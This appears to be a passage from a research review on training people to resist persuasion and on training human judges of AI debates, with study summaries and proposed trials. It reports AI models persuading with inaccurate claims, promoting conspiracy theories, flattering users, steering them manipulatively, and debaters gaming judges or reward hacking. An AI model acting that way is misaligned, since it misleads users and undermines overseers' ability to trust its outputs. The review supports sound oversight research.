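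Content moderators and debate judges have a defined task, so the organizer can show them the same few questions every time. If a checklist takes ten seconds per post, a moderator who handles 200 posts a day spends about 33 minutes a day on it. That may be worthwhile at work, but few people would accept it while scrolling for fun.

Asking people a question is not always enough, because they can ignore their own answers. In *Self-certification*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) had 149 Americans decide whether to share 20 posts about the war in Ukraine, half of them false. Some people first had to say whether each post was true. This widened the gap between how often they shared true and false posts by 5 percentage points, which was not significant with groups of about 50. Others could share only the posts they had marked as true, and their gap widened by 17 points. A checklist may therefore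 work better if people have to follow their answers or explain why they didn't.

Timing may matter as well. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a small study of AI chats, found that warnings people could simply dismiss during the conversation significantly reduced how often they followed manipulative advice. Warnings that required a written reply had no significant effect, and neither did a briefing beforehand.

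The questions themselves should not assume that something is wrong. "How is this post manipulating you?" invites people to find manipulation everywhere. A more neutral checklist for emotional language could ask:

1. What does the message claim, in plain words?
2. What reasons or evidence does it give for the claim?
3. To the best of your knowledge, is the claim true, false or impossible to tell?
4. Does the wording provoke fear or anger in place of reasons?

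Asking about wording last makes it harder for people to let the tone settle whether the claim is true. This order is untested.

None of these experiments compared technique-based training with and without a checklist at the moment of judgment. A trainer could test this with four randomly assigned groups: one with neither, one with only the training, one with only the checklist and one with both. The material should include posts that use several different techniques, ordinary posts and true emotional posts, and the trainer should compare people's decisions as well as their d′ and c. If the checklist alone does as well as the combination, the trainer can drop the training video. If the combination only makes people better at naming the technique, the video is teaching them something they don't use when they judge posts.

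## Preparing people for persuasion by AI systems

Unlike a post or headline, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections and switch arguments when one isn't working. Someone who has learned to spot "Heartless council RIPS the pool away from sobbing children" may be poorly prepared for a chatbot that politely answers each doubt with facts. Whether existing training helps therefore depends on how such systems change people's minds.

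### What makes AI arguments persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the largest experiments on this question with several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

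In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can," moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, moved opinions less than the simplest instruction did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

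Models were also more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was strong (0.76) but very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. It also doesn't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident.

One part of the study is relevant to the worry that AI debaters trained to win will learn to provoke outrage. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. However, the method chose only among replies written under the same instruction, so it could not replace a factual strategy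 with an angry one, and there was no opponent to attack.

Newer work suggests that these abilities have grown and affect behavior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than expert humans, at least in conversations between strangers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had a sizable effect on political behavior in experiments that asked people to sign real British petitions.

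### Facts that are not true

Many of the factual claims in such conversations are wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, so each conversation would have included nine or ten inaccurate ones.

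Those errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the usual instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a stronger one. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checks classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale:

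| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI misled people about as well as it corrected them. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did, and considered the AI no more biased. The instruction cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and hardly changed the correcting effect. False claims seem to matter more here than in the British experiments, probably because facts can support either side of most political disputes, while few support a false conspiracy theory.

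Costello and colleagues reversed the damage by later telling the misled participants what had happened and having the AI rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%. This is encouraging for debates, in which an opponent can rebut a falsehood. But a debate judge would hear the correction from that opponent, and the debater who made the false claim would probably dispute it.

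### Moral and emotional arguments

Outrage can still do harm when facts are more persuasive. Moral reframing can be calm, so its poor result is weak evidence about the effect of an accusation like the one about letting the judge's grandmother die on her kitchen floor. Emotional wording can also hide bad reasoning even if it isn't the most persuasive approach. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that people were worse at detecting fallacies in arguments that AI models had rewritten with emotional framing, using devices such as imagery, storytelling and loaded words. Raters found most of the rewritten arguments more emotional than the originals, though they agreed with one another only weakly.

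Moral persuasion can also work without angry language. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position." To make users judge an act more harshly, it was supposed to raise matters such as irreversible consequences through questions and comparisons, without judging the users or revealing which way it was steering them. Someone who had watched the video on emotional language would find almost nothing to flag in its messages.

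Crossing out the charged words is a useful test for an angry post, but it doesn't help against invented statistics, because the argument still supports its conclusion without those words. The broader briefing by Guo and colleagues covers invented and distorted information, so it fits AI persuasion better than a lesson on emotion alone, but they tested it on short written claims.

People also need to learn which facts to check, since nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. If 62% of the claims are accurate, someone who checks three at random has about a 76% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.62³). If 78% are accurate, the chance is still about 53%. Finding one error is therefore a poor reason to reject everything the AI has said. It is more useful to identify the two or three claims the conclusion depends on and check those.

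### Warning people about the system's motives

A trainer could instead warn people that the AI may be trying to persuade them. This is the forewarning from inoculation theory without the refuted example. Labeling a message as AI-made is not enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research that found such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

A warning about motives worked better in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked with an AI that tried to change their views on housing or another political subject. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%,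 or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take did not significantly improve the result.

The 48% figure may understate how well the warning protected people. The AI usually argued against a participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. Some of the change in the control group was probably of this sort, and a warning could not have prevented it. The figure may also overstate the protection, because people who have just read that an AI is trying to change their minds may be reluctant to admit that it did.

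In the housing experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the AI to use either facts or emotional appeals. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies or topics, although comparisons between individual topics were imprecise. This suggests that a warning about motives can help even when people haven't learned to recognize the technique being used.

Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The political questions had no agreed answer, so the warned participants may have resisted sound arguments as much as misleading ones.

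### When a warning blocks the truth

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how this can happen. The study involved 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs.

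Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favoring the party they opposed. The strongest version also showed Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message but by only 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The strongest message also lowered the share who gave up the misconception entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%, so about 12 more people in every 100 kept at least some belief in it.

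The warned participants wrote and argued more. Inoculation is meant to encourage this kind of counterarguing, but here people used it to defend a mistaken belief against an accurate correction.

Whether a general warning helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI moves people 10 points in each of 100 conversations, toward the truth in 80 and away from it in 20. The net gain is 600 points, and a warning that halves every shift reduces it to 300. If the AI instead misled people in 80 of the conversations, the same warning would reduce a net loss of 600 points to 300. In a debate between two AIs arguing opposite sides, a judge who discounted both equally would still favor the same one.

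A fair test would warn both people whose AI argues for a true conclusion and people whose AI argues for a false one. Costello and colleagues' experiments already include both kinds of conversation, so researchers could add a warning to the same design.

### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to help people better understand the AI system itself. Their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, has learners act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose which acceptable answer would earn a higher reward. Along the way, they produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

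The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and labeled some of them "Featured". The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The payments in the study were imaginary.

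Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may have made people more resistant to requests in general. Trained participants still showed some signs of discernment. Those who agreed to pay gave more to charity than payers in the control group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But each scenario had only about 45 people per group, and these averages exclude everyone who didn't pay.

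It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but neither this knowledge nor their trust in AI explained the lower rate of persuasion. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tutorial changed how people responded to the agents in ways their questionnaires missed. Comparing it with a tutorial that left out the examples of persuasion would show whether learning how language models are trained has any effect.

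The study is also a reason to be cautious about testing such lessons on simulated people. OpenAI had reported that its model got money in up to 57% of attempts when another AI played the target, but only 32.4% of the untrained people in this study agreed to pay the same kind of agent.

### Warnings against flattery

An AI can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and take their side even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Above the chat, participants saw either no label, a note that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," or the same warning with a statement that this harms relationships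 and well-being.

The note that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
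| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06* | −0.01* |

*Not statistically significant.

After the warnings, people thought less of the chatbot but remained about as sure that they were right. A small benefit is possible, because the margins of error for that belief include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

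This result may differ from Orchinik and Rand's because of what the AI was arguing. Their participants usually heard a case against their own view, and a warning gave them a reason to defend it. A warning gives no such reason to someone whose chatbot agrees with her, for example by saying she was right to shout at her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of their labels reduced that feeling.

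In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decisions and found that advice from a sycophantic AI moved them, on average, away from their initial leanings. More flattery weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery.

People's own accounts of an AI are therefore a poor measure of its influence on them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a similar mismatch in spoken conversations, where people's ratings of the AI's persuasiveness did not match the changes in their opinions. After LLMimic, people were less likely to be persuaded but tended to rate the agents as more persuasive. A trainer who only asks people whether a system seems manipulative could reach the wrong conclusion in either direction.

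### Alerts during the conversation

People have to keep a briefing in mind throughout a conversation in which most of the AI's replies may be helpful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared briefings with live alerts in their study of AI Watchdog. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and the chatbot tried to steer them at ten points over 28 turns. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A second AI model monitored the chat, and in the alert conditions a cartoon dog barked when the monitor detected manipulation.

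Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a significant difference, reducing the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to each alert, the share was 63.0%. One of the briefings also had participants write their own example of a manipulative message. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefings or the written replies.

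The alerts did not seem to work by helping participants recognize manipulation techniques. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and went along with 77% of them. The live alerts may have done better than the briefings partly because people have trouble applying a lesson unprompted.

The study covered five kinds of manipulation, none of which was outrage or scapegoating. The alerts' usefulness also depends on the monitor's accuracy. If it often flagged honest advice, people might learn to ignore it or to distrust the chatbot's good suggestions.

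### Practicing with a chatbot

A chatbot can also deliver the training. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one that poses as a debate partner, raises misconceptions and guides the learner to refute them. Like McGuire's early experiments, the study dealt with beliefs most people already hold, including the value of dental hygiene.

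The analysis covered 61 people, who each took four lessons on different subjects. In one they debated the chatbot, in another they read an essay supporting the true belief, and in a third they wrote their own refutations. The fourth had no preparation. Each lesson ended with a misleading five-paragraph essay. The table shows how far people's certainty about the true belief changed on a 15-point scale:

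| Preparation | From just before the misleading essay to after it | Over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The chatbot protected people best by the first measure, but people who only read lost the least certainty over the whole lesson. The two columns aren't fully consistent, probably because the researchers removed outliers before analyzing the results.

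The statistical tests are also mixed. The chatbot did significantly better than no preparation when the two were directly compared. It also did better than reading and writing after adjusting for how easily each person was swayed without preparation. But the overall tests of these measures showed no significant differences, and neither did a model that accounted for differences between people and topics. The chatbot is therefore promising, but there is little evidence so far that it works better than an essay.

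Szabó and colleagues also taught people answers to particular misconceptions rather than techniques, and tested them immediately afterward with a static essay. To prepare people for an AI that argues back, trainers could use a practice chatbot that defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, sometimes calmly and sometimes with outrage. Learners would identify the claims the chatbot's argument depended on, say whether they accepted the argument, and then get feedback on both judgments.

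## Training human judges of AI debates

Someone who talks with one persuasive AI has to find the flaws in its argument without help. In a debate, a second AI looks for them, and the judge only has to decide which side is right. Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed AI debate, and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments with people could show whether they judge debates well enough.

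Irving and Askell expected debate to produce fairer verdicts than a biased judge would reach alone, provided the judge is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias. If the judge gladly accepts anything that supports the bias, they expected debaters to learn to exploit it. Debate might therefore improve verdicts when judges are above some level of ability and worsen them when judges are below it. They called this threshold only an intuition and did not know whether most people were above it.

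They hoped to find or train "superjudges," by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability had improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the gain was still there one to two years later. The analogy has a weakness, because debaters can learn to fool a particular kind of judge, a problem forecasters don't face when predicting something like an election.

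Irving and Askell also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether calm, factual debates are easier to judge than emotional ones. Much of this is still unsettled. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgment and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, asks how to reduce the systematic errors that human judges introduce into AI training.

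*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* provides partial evidence about emotional debates. Its emotional rewording of arguments made people 5.5% less accurate at saying whether an argument was fallacious and lowered their scores for naming the fallacy by 14.5%. But people judged each argument on its own, with no opponent to point out the flaw.

### What experiments with human judges found

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results, including a 2022 finding that short debates did not help judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

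The results improved in 2023, when Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, they report that judges were more accurate and needed less information with debate than with consultancy. They hired human debaters, some through New York University's debate team, and compared them with AI debaters. The more skilled human debaters made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A skilled adviser who is wrong can mislead a judge more easily when no opponent replies.

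In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate about texts that the judges could not see. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates again helped human judges substantially, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness improved the verdicts further. This result is evidence against the fear that making debaters more persuasive must favor the wrong side. However, in some experiments of this kind, debaters could cite quotations that the judge knew were genuine, and few policy debates have such an easy way to check claims.

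Two newer experiments recorded what judges believed beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The AI debaters cited sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Carro and colleagues instead chose scientific subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each method:

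| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| COVID-19, skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Unfamiliar science | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an advantage over consultancy of 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for skeptics. But debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time.

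Debate helped despite the judges' prior beliefs, but the experiment was a weak test of this because the skeptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Their general views had not misled them much on these claims.

The 16-point gain on unfamiliar science may also be partly luck. Before the debate, those judges were right less than half the time, so guessing again would probably have brought them closer to 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% comes from about 90 people, too few to show clearly that they did better than guessing.

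Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement when they combined several judges' verdicts. Voting, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. An organizer with a limited budget might therefore get more accurate verdicts from three independent judges than from one trained judge. Voting helps less if the judges share a weakness, because a speech that sways most of them through outrage will also win the vote.

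### Noticing a tactic without judging better

No published experiment appears to have taught debate judges to recognize rhetorical techniques and then measured their verdicts. The closest evidence is in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: logical fallacies, jargon, padding, or anchoring, which here meant tying every later argument to the facts in its opening speech. None of the tactics was emotional, and the debaters could not make up facts.

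The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers could not establish an effect for any single tactic. The overall figure may overstate how well such tactics usually work, because the researchers kept only the manipulative debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating. In the manipulated debates 55.2% said they had, compared with 48.6% in the ordinary ones, a d′ of only about 0.17. Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates correctly named the side using the tactic. Of these 88, 47.7% chose that side, compared with 63.2% of the other judges of manipulated debates.

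Yet judges who correctly named the side using the tactic were no more accurate about the culprit than other judges (52.3% against 51.2%). The truthful side had used the tactics as often as the other side, so resisting them led judges away from the truth as often as toward it. It is also unclear whether noticing the tactic changed any verdicts. Judges were asked about it only after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

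Experience did not seem to help. Judges who said they knew the tactic well were as likely to follow it as anyone else, and experienced debate judges were no more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave everyone a practice debate with feedback, so they could not test whether feedback improves judging. Self-reported familiarity is also a poor proxy for having been taught about the tactic.

Confidence did not indicate accuracy either, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues had found the opposite, with accuracy of 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judges who were at least 75% confident. An organizer who plans to rely on confident verdicts should first check that confident judges are more accurate on the kind of question being debated.

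Judges may benefit more from looking at the evidence than from looking for tactics. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks pointed to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A lesson should therefore teach judges to ask which fact would settle the question, without telling them what kind of fact to prefer.

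### How a debate differs from a news feed

Almost all the evidence on technique-based training comes from single posts and feeds. A debate differs from a feed in several ways that affect whether the training will help:

| | News feed | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People scroll past most posts | The judge reads both sides and has to decide |
| Reminders | Nobody asks whether a post is manipulative | The organizer can show the same questions every time |
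| Replies | A rebuttal rarely appears next to the post | The opponent can name the tactic and supply the missing facts |
| Distrust | A reader can reject everything | The judge has to choose a side |
| Adaptation | Publishers adjust to a broad audience | Training can optimize debaters against one kind of judge |

The first three differences favor training, partly because the judge can get help spotting the tactic. In the debate about the night ambulance crew, the honest debater can point out that the line about the grandmother doesn't address the 12,000 minutes saved in town.

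The judge has to choose a side, so distrusting both debaters equally matters less than distrusting whichever one sounds angrier. One argument against training judges is that the debaters may learn to get around what the judges have been taught.

### A small gain that hides a large loss

Suppose one side in each debate uses outrage, and that it is the wrong side in 60% of debates. Training raises accuracy by 8 points in those debates, because judges see that the anger covers a weak case. In the other 40%, the right side is the angry one, and training lowers accuracy by 10 points. The net effect is

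0.60 × 8 − 0.40 × 10 = 4.8 − 4.0 = +0.8 points.

The measured gain would be ten times as large in a trial that tested only debates in which the wrong side was angry. The break-even point is also close, at about 56%. If the wrong side were the angry one in a smaller share of debates than that, the same training would make judges less accurate overall.

Signal detection shows what has happened to these judges. Count a vote against the angry side as a hit when that side is wrong and as a false alarm when it is right. With invented starting accuracies of 62% and 78%, the results are:

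| | Accuracy when the wrong side is angry (H) | Accuracy when the right side is angry (1 − F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 78% | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| After training | 70% | 68% | 0.99 | −0.03 |

Overall accuracy has risen from 68.4% to 69.2%, but d′ has fallen slightly, so the judges are no better at telling when anger accompanies a bad case. They have become more willing to vote against the angry side, which raises accuracy because the wrong side is angry slightly more often. That gain could disappear as soon as the debaters change their behavior.

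### How debaters could respond to trained judges

Irving and Askell wanted experimenters to measure how well judges do against debaters who are trying their hardest, since a judge who catches clumsy liars might still be fooled by practiced ones. Recent work with AI judges suggests that this is a serious concern. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that training models through debate reduces reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task well), compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. The researchers who ran that experiment still expect that, with current models and methods, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless someone restricts the debaters.

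The researchers used an AI judge, whose weaknesses differ from people's. But a model that predicts human verdicts may end up judging most debates, and debaters could test thousands of arguments on it. Training human judges to resist outrage could cause at least three problems.

**Calm but misleading arguments.** If outrage stops winning, debaters will probably stop using it. The training would then have succeeded, even if judges had no outrage left to spot. But the debater who wants to keep the ambulance in the village could switch to a calmer argument: "Survival from cardiac arrest falls by roughly a tenth for each minute without treatment. Four more minutes on 300 calls a year will therefore cost many lives." This argument gives a reason and uses no charged words. It misleads because most ambulance calls are not cardiac arrests, and the same reasoning would apply even more strongly to the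 4,000 town calls.

A judge trained only on emotional language might trust this speech more because it sounds measured. The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured came entirely from unemotional tactics, so debaters who give up outrage have other ways to win. The lesson should therefore include calm falsehoods, and judges should ask the same questions about the evidence regardless of tone.

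A debater who knows that the judge has taken a course on fear appeals can exploit that training by falsely accusing an opponent of manipulation. Suppose the opponent gives good evidence that a delay will kill accident victims with heavy bleeding. The debater can respond with a single sentence that sounds helpful to the judge: "That is exactly the kind of scare tactic you have been warned about."

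Judges could require a debater who accuses an opponent of manipulation to quote the words and say what reason is missing. If the argument still supports its conclusion without the charged words, the accusation fails. The original proposal recommends penalizing misleading behavior when it is exposed. Judges could also penalize false accusations, since debaters would otherwise have little to lose by making them in every debate. Even a fair accusation should count only against the passage it concerns, because a debater who is manipulative in one speech can still be right about the question.

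Sometimes the honest debater has good reason to sound frightened. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* notes that fear is justified when the house is burning. Suppose the debate is about whether to evacuate a school, and the honest debater says, "The gas reading is four times the safe limit and there are children in that building. Get them out now!" If the opponent recommends waiting calmly for a second reading, a judge who has learned to mark down alarm will side with the opponent.

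If judges always vote against debaters who sound alarmed, honest debaters will learn to describe a gas leak in the same even tone as a parking dispute, and judges will lose a useful sign of how much is at stake. In some practice debates, therefore, the frightened or angry side should be right.

An organizer could instead restrict the debaters to calm language, or have another model rewrite both sides neutrally before the judge reads them. Either method would remove outrage without training judges. But rewriting would give the rewriting model power over the arguments, and neither method would address calm deception. A trial of judge training could include a group that reads rewritten debates, because training is hard to justify if rewriting works just as well.

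### A trial of judge training

Researchers could test the training by randomly assigning judges to three groups:

1. No training. These judges watch an unrelated video of the same length.
2. Technique-based training on outrage and scapegoating, with practice and feedback.
3. The same training with an accuracy prompt before it and a decoupling reminder during it.

Each judge would then decide ten debates on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge does not. Both sides would stay calm in four debates, the side defending the wrong answer would use outrage in three, and the side defending the correct answer would use it in three. The researchers would write all three versions of every debate with the same facts, and each judge would see only one version of each debate. Any difference in the judges' decisions between versions would come from the outrage, not the subject.

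The trial needs many different questions. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. The trial should also vary the speaking order within each question. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to order, but each story always had the same order, so the truthful side may have gone first in the easier stories.

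Suppose untrained judges are right 70% of the time and the researchers want to detect a rise to 76%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent verdicts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855,

or about 860 after rounding up. Verdicts from the same judge are not fully independent, because some people are better at judging than others. If the correlation between a judge's verdicts is 0.05 and each judge decides ten debates, the number has to increase by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. Each group then needs about 1,240 verdicts, which is 124 judges. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate verdicts in total, so a trial of this kind would be considerably larger.

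Even that would not be enough to detect the most important harm, a loss of accuracy in debates where the right side is angry. Each group of 124 judges would give only 372 verdicts on such debates, and detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 64% would take about 350 judges per group. Researchers could easily miss a loss of that size and might wrongly conclude that the training was safe.

Judges should give their verdict before they are asked which side, if either, used outrage in place of reasons, because the question would remind the untrained group to look for outrage. The researchers should report accuracy separately for calm debates, debates in which the incorrect side is angry, and debates in which the correct side is angry. Since each side is angry equally often in the trial, they should also recalculate the overall effect to reflect how common each type of debate is in practice.

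Comparing the second group with the third would show whether the prompt and the reminder protect angry speakers who are right. If the third group still loses accuracy on debates where the angry speaker is right, the reminder has not worked, even if the judges can repeat it accurately.

A second stage would let the debaters adapt to the trained judges. The researchers could train a model to predict these judges' verdicts, then have the debaters use it to choose their most effective replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they optimized a chatbot for persuasion. New judges from all three groups would decide these debates. The debaters should also practice against a model of untrained judges, to separate the effect of training from the effect of stronger debaters. If the trained judges' advantage disappears once the debaters have practiced, the first stage measured only how judges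 do against opponents who did not know about the lesson. Judges who will work for months should also repeat the test later, with boosters in between.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The trial depends on knowing which side is right, but many important debates are about values, such as how much extra waiting in a village is acceptable to save time in a town. Carro and colleagues left such questions out because a change in a judge's opinion would not show that the judgment had improved. Researchers can still measure some kinds of error in these debates.

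Irving and Askell suggest starting from a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded either White or African American. The name changed how often employers called back. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved the job, but most people agree that the name should not have decided it. Similarly, people who disagree about the ambulance may still agree that the verdict should not depend on whether someone mentions a grandmother's kitchen floor.

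Researchers could therefore give one group of judges the original debate and another group a version in neutral language. Suppose 58% of the first group vote to keep the crew in the village, compared with 44% of the second. The wording moved the result by 14 points. If trained judges shift by only 5 points, the training has made them less sensitive to wording.

The neutral version has to keep the moral argument. "It is unfair to make villagers wait longer because there are few of them" is a claim about justice and belongs in the debate. Reducing it to "village response times would rise" would remove the moral reason as well as the tone. People who support each side should check that the rewrite still includes their argument.

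Judges should also see a version in which a relevant fact has changed, because a judge who always votes for the first speaker would perfectly pass a test that changes only the wording. For example, the village calls might be mostly farm accidents with heavy bleeding instead of routine transfers. If this moves untrained judges by 20 points and trained judges by 19, the trained judges are still responding to reasons. If it moves trained judges by only 6, the lesson has made them less responsive to suffering as well as to rhetoric.

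AI systems that stand in for human judges need the same tests. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that anger and disgust generally made models condemn a claim more strongly, whether or not the claim was valid. The effect varied between models and was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash.

Researchers should record judges' views before the debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that prior beliefs played a significant role when AI models judged debates on subjective questions. Researchers can check whether training has increased myside bias in human judges by giving the outraged speech to each side in turn and comparing how far it moves judges who agree with that side and judges who don't.

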